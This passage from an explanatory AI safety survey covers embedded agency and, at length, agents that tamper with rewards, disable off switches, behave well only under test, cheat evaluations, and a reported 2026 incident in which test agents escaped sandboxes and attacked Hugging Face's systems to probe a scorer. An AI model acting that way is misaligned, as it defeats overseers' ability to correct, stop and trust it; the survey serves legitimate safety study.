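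AIXI also takes no time to think. It compares every program between one step and the next, while a real robot that spends a minute comparing routes arrives a minute late. Even with a faster computer, an agent inside the world would be smaller than the world and couldn't store a complete description of it. If the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses, some guarantees still hold. Compared with any program of $n$ bits, AIXI's method of prediction loses at most $n$ bits of accuracy in total, however long it runs. But the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden variables may be badly wrong. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An agent could also know the right laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they imply, whereas standard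 Bayesian reasoning assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs.

An agent that can reason about itself may get even simple choices wrong. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it always takes the $5. The argument concerns the sentence P, "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0":

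1. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5.
2. P would then be true. The $5 yields $5, and in logic, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this by going through steps 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove step 3 can also prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

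One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take unexpected actions, so that it learns what each one leads to. But the agent can learn the wrong lesson when other people can predict its behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an excellent judge of character interviewing someone for a job as a security guard. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, but won't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

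In another of their examples, an agent loses money by being predictable. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then gives his honest probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, but Bob knows how she thinks. If she shows every low card, he can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar on each high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents, against 25 cents if she never shows a card. In AIXI's formula, the environment receives the agent's actions but not the rule that chooses them, so the formula cannot represent someone like Bob, who responds to the rule.

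### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct repair is to require the agent's hypotheses to explain its actions too. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already raised the idea of treating actions as random variables. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that researchers usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. They call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation and a reward.

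This changes how the agent learns. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence for or against any hypothesis, but joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted them. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the hall floor is dry and the robot crosses it with probability 0.9. In the other, the floor is wet and the robot crosses it with probability 0.1. When ordinary AIXI considers crossing, it gives a dry floor a probability of 0.5. Joint AIXI gives it 0.9, because crossing would be evidence that the floor is dry. Jeffrey's theory also treats actions as evidence, which is why it made a visit to the doctor look like a bad idea.

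Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. They adapt an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match its action. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards, given the actions, falls towards zero.

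Suppose it gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 on infinitely many steps. After 132 of those steps, the probability of the whole series is below one in a million, and it keeps falling. In ordinary AIXI, by contrast, if the echo program is 20 bits long, its weight alone keeps the probability of the series above $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, forever.

*Normalisation* repairs this by rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 when some hypotheses stop making predictions. If the correct reward has a probability of 0.54 and the wrong one 0.06, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, the probability of the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions.

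Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's lasting doubt about the echo must be probability that it gives to neither reward, because the wrong reward's share tends to zero with normalisation. Joint AIXI learns not to expect the wrong reward, but it keeps expecting that there may be no reward at all. Whether this matters depends on how the agent treats the missing probability, as it did for death and ignorance.

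The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and the sequences that cause it are uncomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They also leave open whether normalisation helps in random environments, though they doubt it. They conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to keep actions out of the hypotheses.

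### Agents inside their own hypotheses

Other repairs change what the hypotheses can contain. Two agents that predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because each simulation contains another. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program prints 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

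With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that includes all the computable ones and the best responses to beliefs about the class. An ordinary program can approximate these strategies with guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated in their 2025 paper on embeddedness. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own thinking.

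Self-AIXI replaces long-range planning with self-prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent keeps a weighted mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its own actions well. It then looks only one step ahead and chooses the action with the highest estimated value, given how it expects to behave afterwards. But it treats the agent and the environment as independent, so learning about itself doesn't help it predict a copy of itself in the environment.

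Orseau and Ring's *space-time embedded* agents go furthest in removing the line between agent and environment. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. The model omits none of the difficulties, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that one with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its measure of intelligence relies on an imagined superintelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside, so there is still a line between the designer and the universe.

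*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that model one another. Each agent has hypotheses about *universes*, which include both the agent and its surroundings, so its own actions are evidence about what similar agents will do. The agent gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe is simpler when the agents in it are similar. If a robot's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two identical robots takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two robots with unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000.

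This matters in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its twin's choice as given should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the twin does. But if it thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating has an expected value of $3s$ and defecting has an expected value of $s + 5(1-s)$. Cooperating is better when $s$ is above 5/7, so two exact copies that reason this way get 3 each instead of 1.

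Critics can object that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the link between copies is real and that an agent that ignores it predicts the world less accurately. Their reply supports using the link for prediction, but a causal decision theorist can accept the prediction and still defect. The convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues also assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. To meet this condition, they design a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

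### Where does the agent end?

All these models start with something already identified as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even this depends on choices made by whoever is describing the system. They use an account of agency with four conditions, and find that each requires such a choice:

| A system is an agent if it | What an observer must first choose |
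|---|---|
| is separate from its surroundings | where to draw the boundary |
| is the source of its own actions | which causal variables to include |
| has a goal | what makes a goal meaningful |
| adapts its behaviour to its inputs | which changes count as adapting |

A person may use a stick to feel their way, and we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world. We could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To rule out such goals we need a further principle, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

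Moving the boundary can also change whether the agent's behaviour is optimal. Suppose a robot always commands its wheels to go forward, but they slip on 10% of steps. If the boundary runs between the computer and the wheels, slipping is part of the environment and the robot's policy may be the best available. If the wheels are part of the agent and their movement is the action, the robot moves forward on only 90% of steps, and its policy looks worse than one that always moves forward.

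Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They acknowledge that the boundary may differ from the other three choices, since two boundaries may pick out two different systems. The argument also doesn't imply that every boundary is equally good. Someone repairing the robot needs to separate the computer from the wheels, while someone keeping a child out of its way can treat them as one.

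### Agents smaller than their world

The line between agent and environment can also come from the physics of a world instead of an observer's choice. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers worlds that can run any algorithm and in which each small region changes according to its immediate neighbours. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the eight cells around it. An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

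They prove that the usual picture is exactly right if, over some number of steps, the outside world can influence the internal cells only through the input cells. The agent then follows a policy that uses memory, and the rest of the world is a partially observable MDP.

An agent's size limits what it can do. An agent with ten two-coloured internal cells has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. So it can't wait 2,000 steps before ringing a bell for the first time, though a larger agent could. Every agent in such a world has a limit of this kind, because each occupies a finite part of an infinite grid.

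Lewandowski and colleagues also propose an objective called *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In their experiments, they measure it by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that stops. An agent that stops learning is then suboptimal, whatever its size. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, networks built from linear layers sustained interactivity and did better with more capacity, but nonlinear networks did not sustain it.

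But the need to keep learning comes from this objective, not from being embedded. A parcel robot in an unchanging house may have a fixed best route that fits easily in its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues say it is speculative to claim that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation.

### When the line is good enough

Few physical agents have a perfect boundary, but an approximate one may be enough. The line between agent and environment is itself an abstraction, which replaces billions of changing voltages in a robot's computer with a short list of actions. Let $M$ be the detailed state of the computer, $A$ the robot's actions and $W$ some distant part of the world. The line loses nothing relevant to $W$ if

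$$P(W \mid M, A) = P(W \mid A).$$

Once we know what the robot did, we can learn nothing more about things far away from the details of its computer. This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the actions as the summary. It often holds approximately, because noise in the motors, the floor and the air wipes out most of the detail. Someone in the next room can tell that the robot has turned left, but not which transistor switched first. If a similar condition holds in the other direction, the robot's observations summarise everything distant that affects it.

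This also makes Abel and colleagues' choice of boundaries less of a problem. We could say that the robot begins at its camera lens, at the light sensor or at the cable behind it. All three carry nearly the same information about a distant door, so the choice hardly affects a model of how the robot finds the door.

The condition fails when something far away depends on how the agent works as well as on what it does. Bob's guess depends on the rule Alice follows, even if she has shown no card. If a copy of the robot works in another building, we can learn what the copy will do at a junction the first robot has never reached by reading the first robot's program, but not from the first robot's actions so far.

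An agent can also fail through physical effects that its model ignores. Long calculations drain the battery, so a robot may stop halfway down the hall even though every command was to move forward. Heat or radio noise from its computer may reveal what it is calculating to anyone with a good enough sensor. Details that are safe to ignore when predicting one step ahead may also matter when predicting ten. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's colour one step ahead depends on 9 cells, but its colour ten steps ahead may depend on 441.

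An agent's own actions can also make the condition fail. If the robot can reach the shelf where its computer stands, an ordinary movement of its arm can change the program that chooses its next movement, or the reward the program receives.

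## What happens when an agent can change something its model treats as fixed?

A Markov decision process assumes that the reward function never changes, that the action the agent chooses is the action that happens, and that the agent keeps acting until the process ends. In the parcel robot's house, these assumptions depend on a program that computes the reward, a cable to the wheels and a power switch. The robot may be able to reach any of them, and its owner will sometimes want to use the switch.

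### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device, which they called the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They described it as a function $d$, so when the environment sends $o_e$, the agent receives $o = d(o_e)$. They argued that whether an agent uses the box depends on what it values.

| Type of agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
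|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | reward | yes, to see the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal quickly | yes, to see that it has arrived |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its observations | yes, because the box is easier to predict than the world |
| Knowledge-seeking | exploring what it doesn't know | not consistently |

Searching for the box can be worthwhile even if the reinforcement-learning agent isn't sure that it exists. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 per step, the box would show a reward of 1 per step, and looking for it takes 5 steps that earn nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the agent gives up 5 × 0.8 = 4 in reward by searching. If it has a 10% chance of finding the box, the expected gain is 0.1 × 995 × 0.2 = 19.9, which is more than the 4 it gives up.

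Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau stated their arguments formally but did not give complete proofs. The arguments also concern agents that choose their actions to maximise a quantity computed from their observations, and a trained system may not work this way.

### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to corrupt its reward. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. In *RF-input tampering*, it changes the information the program receives, as the delusion box does. The parcel robot could rewrite the program, or hold a photograph of a delivered parcel in front of the camera. The boat that earned points by moving back and forth over one tile exploited a badly designed reward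 without interfering with the reward process, so the paper doesn't count such cases as tampering.

They use *causal influence diagrams* to analyse tampering. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are rewards, circles are everything else, and solid arrows show what can influence what. An agent has a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. An ordinary MDP has the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, in which an action changes the state and the state determines the reward. If the agent can also change the reward function $\Theta$, there is a second path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

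Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two tiles on the floor represent the reward function's settings, $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The agent receives

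$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set the rewards for diamonds and rocks both to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

Everitt and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can't show whether an agent has tampered. The same states and transitions could describe a game in which stepping on the tiles is a legitimate move. Someone has to specify that the tiles represent the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone.

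### Judging plans by the current reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization*. At step $k$, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Suppose a dial in the hall changes the parcel robot's reward from −1 to +10 per step, and turning it adds 2 steps to the four-step route. An ordinary reward maximiser turns the dial and then walks around for as long as it can. A robot that judges routes by its current reward function still counts −1 for each step, so it leaves the dial alone and takes the direct route, which scores −4, while a route past the dial scores at most −6.

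The robot's behaviour also depends on whether it takes into account what it would do after a change to its reward. If it does, it foresees that turning the dial would make it wander around without delivering the parcel, which is bad by its current reward, so it has a reason to keep everyone away from the dial, including an owner who wants to correct a mistake. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current reward, it has no reason to stop the owner or to prevent accidental changes. If a floor switch with the same effect as the dial lay on its direct route, the robot would step on it and start wandering.

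In the grid, the agent that considers future changes to its reward function avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores future changes lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

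Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour, and that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is installed. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, because an agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The version in which the agent considers future changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

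The remedy doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with the reward function's inputs. If the function takes its input from a camera, the agent can still score well under the current function by showing the camera a photograph of a delivered parcel. Hibbard's proposal to base utility on a learned model addresses input tampering, and Everitt and colleagues argue that a design can combine protections against tampering with the reward function and with its inputs.

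### Learning under interruption

A robot that learns from experience may treat its owner's interventions as part of the task. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person must shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent going in and out, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the outdoor job matters more. A robot might also learn to disable the button that stops it.

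Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. After a history $h$, the robot follows

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as stopping. $I(h)$ says how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability of one but rises towards 1 over time. The robot's own policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

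An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets doesn't meet this standard. In one example, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it earns 1 per step but people may interrupt it. An interrupted step earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 once the chance of interruption reaches one half, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it.

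Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. They show that Sarsa, a related algorithm, is not, but that a simple change makes it so. Even an ideal agent that no computer could run can be safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments, so a highly intelligent agent doesn't have to resist interruption.

The Q-learning theorem assumes bounded rewards and a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so the probability of interruption may approach 1 but can't be 1 from the start. These conditions don't fit irreversible acts. If smashing the stop button is one of the robot's actions, the proof requires the robot to smash it infinitely often, which is possible only if someone repairs it each time. *Safely Interruptible Agents* also covers only one learner.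 *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that agents in a group may learn from each other's interruptions, so the definition of safe interruptibility doesn't extend naturally to them.

### Which algorithms notice an override?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study anything that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one, such as a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They extend an MDP with a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

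In their main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward is flawed, so exploiting the task earns more than completing it (1 instead of 0 in simulation, and 3 instead of 2 in reality). If the agent enters reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the task there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which earns −3. The environment reverses the agent's first choice 10% of the time so that agents experience both settings. The table shows what four algorithms learned in this experiment and in two small grids, with the rewards for runs in which the first choice was not reversed.

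| Algorithm | Enters | In simulation | In reality | Reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 3 | yes | no |

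Q-learning ignores the override because it updates its estimate for the action that was carried out. When the supervisor changes "exploit" to "abort", the reward of −3 lowers the estimate for "abort", and the estimate for "exploit" stays at 3. Q-learning values the reality state by the highest estimate among the actions there, so it keeps going back. Virtual Sarsa makes the same mistake because it values the next state by the action its own policy would choose there. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually carried out next. It learns to avoid reality because entering it leads to an abort, but it would still try to exploit the task if it were there.

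Evolution strategies try whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward. The resulting agent completes the task in simulation, passes the test, and then exploits the task in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn". They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor, although these algorithms get less reward. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.

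In the off-switch grid, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first disables the switch. In the whisky grid, drinking gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. The algorithms that ignore overrides leave the switch alone but drink the whisky, while the others disable the switch and avoid the whisky. To get the right behaviour in both grids, a designer can have Q-learning record the action the drunk agent chose rather than the random one it took, which treats the stumbling as part of the environment's response. This works only when the override depends on just the policy's choice in the current state. The convergence proofs are also for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, which is impossible for a system that works with ordinary text.

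### Does training make reward the goal?

The delusion box shows what an agent would do if it aimed at reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training with rewards doesn't generally produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, mostly those for recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because this would train it to press buttons instead.

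Turner answers the objection that training favours agents that get more reward by arguing that it equally favours anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings, training favours agents that approach red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Some learning algorithms provably converge on a policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore everything, which real agents don't do. Applied to a person, the proofs would imply that they must eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug if it is rewarding enough.

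Turner limits the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the essay, mentions that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One reason for doubt is that a method that does no planning can still train a network that plans. Turner also says he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. These are trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about scoring well, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

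### When cheating changes the measurement

Recent evaluations show AI agents interfering with their own scoring. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

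| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. The first comes from its standard method. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

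This problem doesn't depend on the model's goals. A scorer that gives the same mark to a solution and a successful cheat misses the difference the test is meant to measure. However, METR's definition of cheating covers both tampering and exploiting a flawed test, so its cheating rate is not a rate of tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in *sandboxes*, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet. The test was also designed on the assumption that they couldn't communicate with one another. But the agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal service for installing software. According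 to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or resources for the group. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

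They had also misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI says that most of them already had a correct answer, obtained by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

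### What the theory predicts

The causal diagrams show why the test's design offered no protection once isolation failed. The design had no path from an agent's actions to other agents or to Hugging Face, so an agent could not have an incentive to influence either. The real network contained both paths, which made such incentives possible. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, so the diagrams can't be used to predict an attack.

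The resemblance to the delusion box is weaker. Ring and Orseau's agents alter their own observations to see more reward, whereas the agents in July were trying to influence an external scorer, during a test whose score went to the testers. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which is hard to explain if each was only maximising its own score.

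Turner's account of reward as a training signal fits part of the evidence better. OpenAI found that searches for hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced this behaviour. A model with such habits might search for the scorer in a test even when this earns it nothing. But the agents also reasoned at length about how to pass, as an agent aiming for a high score would. Their actions fit either explanation, and their written reasoning doesn't show which is right, because an agent may care about passing for its own sake or only as a sign that it has done the task. A better test would follow Turner's definition and make an agent choose between completing a task but getting a failing mark and leaving it undone but getting a passing one.

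Langlois and Everitt's experiment is also relevant to interpreting a drop in cheating. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests OpenAI would notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the experiment, the agent that passed the supervisor's test did so by completing the task in simulation, but it still exploited the real task.

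## Can a different choice of what to leave out make an agent safer?

A supervisor can't rely on tests alone if an agent might behave well only during tests. Some researchers therefore try to design agents that have no reason to resist or mislead a supervisor. Four of their designs do this by changing what the agent's objective contains. One keeps uncertainty that an ordinary reward function omits. The other three leave out distant rewards, effects that pass through certain parts of the world, or comparisons between an early shutdown and a late one.

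### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent that is unsure which reward function is right can usually use the average of the candidates. If a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, the agent can treat it as worth 0 and lose nothing, provided it can't find out more about the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this condition fails when a person can switch the agent off, because pressing the switch reveals something about what the person wants.

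In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much a plan is worth to that person. It can carry out the plan at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the person knows which.

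- **Act at once:** ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Wait:** ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The robot does best to wait, because the person will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan expects 9.9 from waiting and only 9.8 from acting. This advantage depends on the robot treating the person's choice as evidence about the plan. If the robot models the switch as a random event unrelated to whether the plan is good, waiting averages the expected results of acting and switching off, so it can't be better than both.

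People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan is good, and suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$10\,p(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)\,e = 10\,(p - e),$$

while acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$. When $p$ is ½, waiting is worth 5 if the person never errs, 3 if they err 20% of the time, and nothing if they choose at random. In general, waiting beats acting only if $e$ is less than $1 - p$, so a robot that is 95% sure of its plan will bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

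A robot can be right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the same calculation leads an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

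The main objection is that the uncertainty may not last. In the game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A defender can reply that the robot will decide well if it has learned what people want. It can learn this only if the right answer is among the possibilities it considers. If the parcel robot is unsure only about how to weigh speed against battery use, its owner's protests can't teach it that the vase matters.

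### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share the person's utility as their payoff, but the machine is uncertain what that utility is. The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

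In their example, a person wants to delete some files and her AI assistant has obtained code to do it. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoffs from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
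|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. She stops it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Overall, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows from the waiting that the code is modern, so she always makes the right choice. Legacy code yields 1 on average and modern code 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75. An assistant whose goals are the same as hers therefore bypasses her off switch half the time.

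If the person could see the type of code herself, always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, without doing worse, the assistant can always defer to a perfectly rational person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, telling the person more, telling the assistant less, or letting the two exchange limited messages can each make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

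Bypassing the person benefits her in this model because the assistant shares her goal and has correct information. A designer who doubts either of these might accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75 to get an assistant that always asks. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking has no downside, so it doesn't show how the trade-off changes when a busy person has to answer hundreds of requests.

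### Rewards for one step at a time

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to consult people about its plan. Another approach is to avoid training it to make long plans that people don't understand. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes this under the name "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, at least two of which are needed to get the reward.

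Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains an action $a$ in state $s$ only on

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

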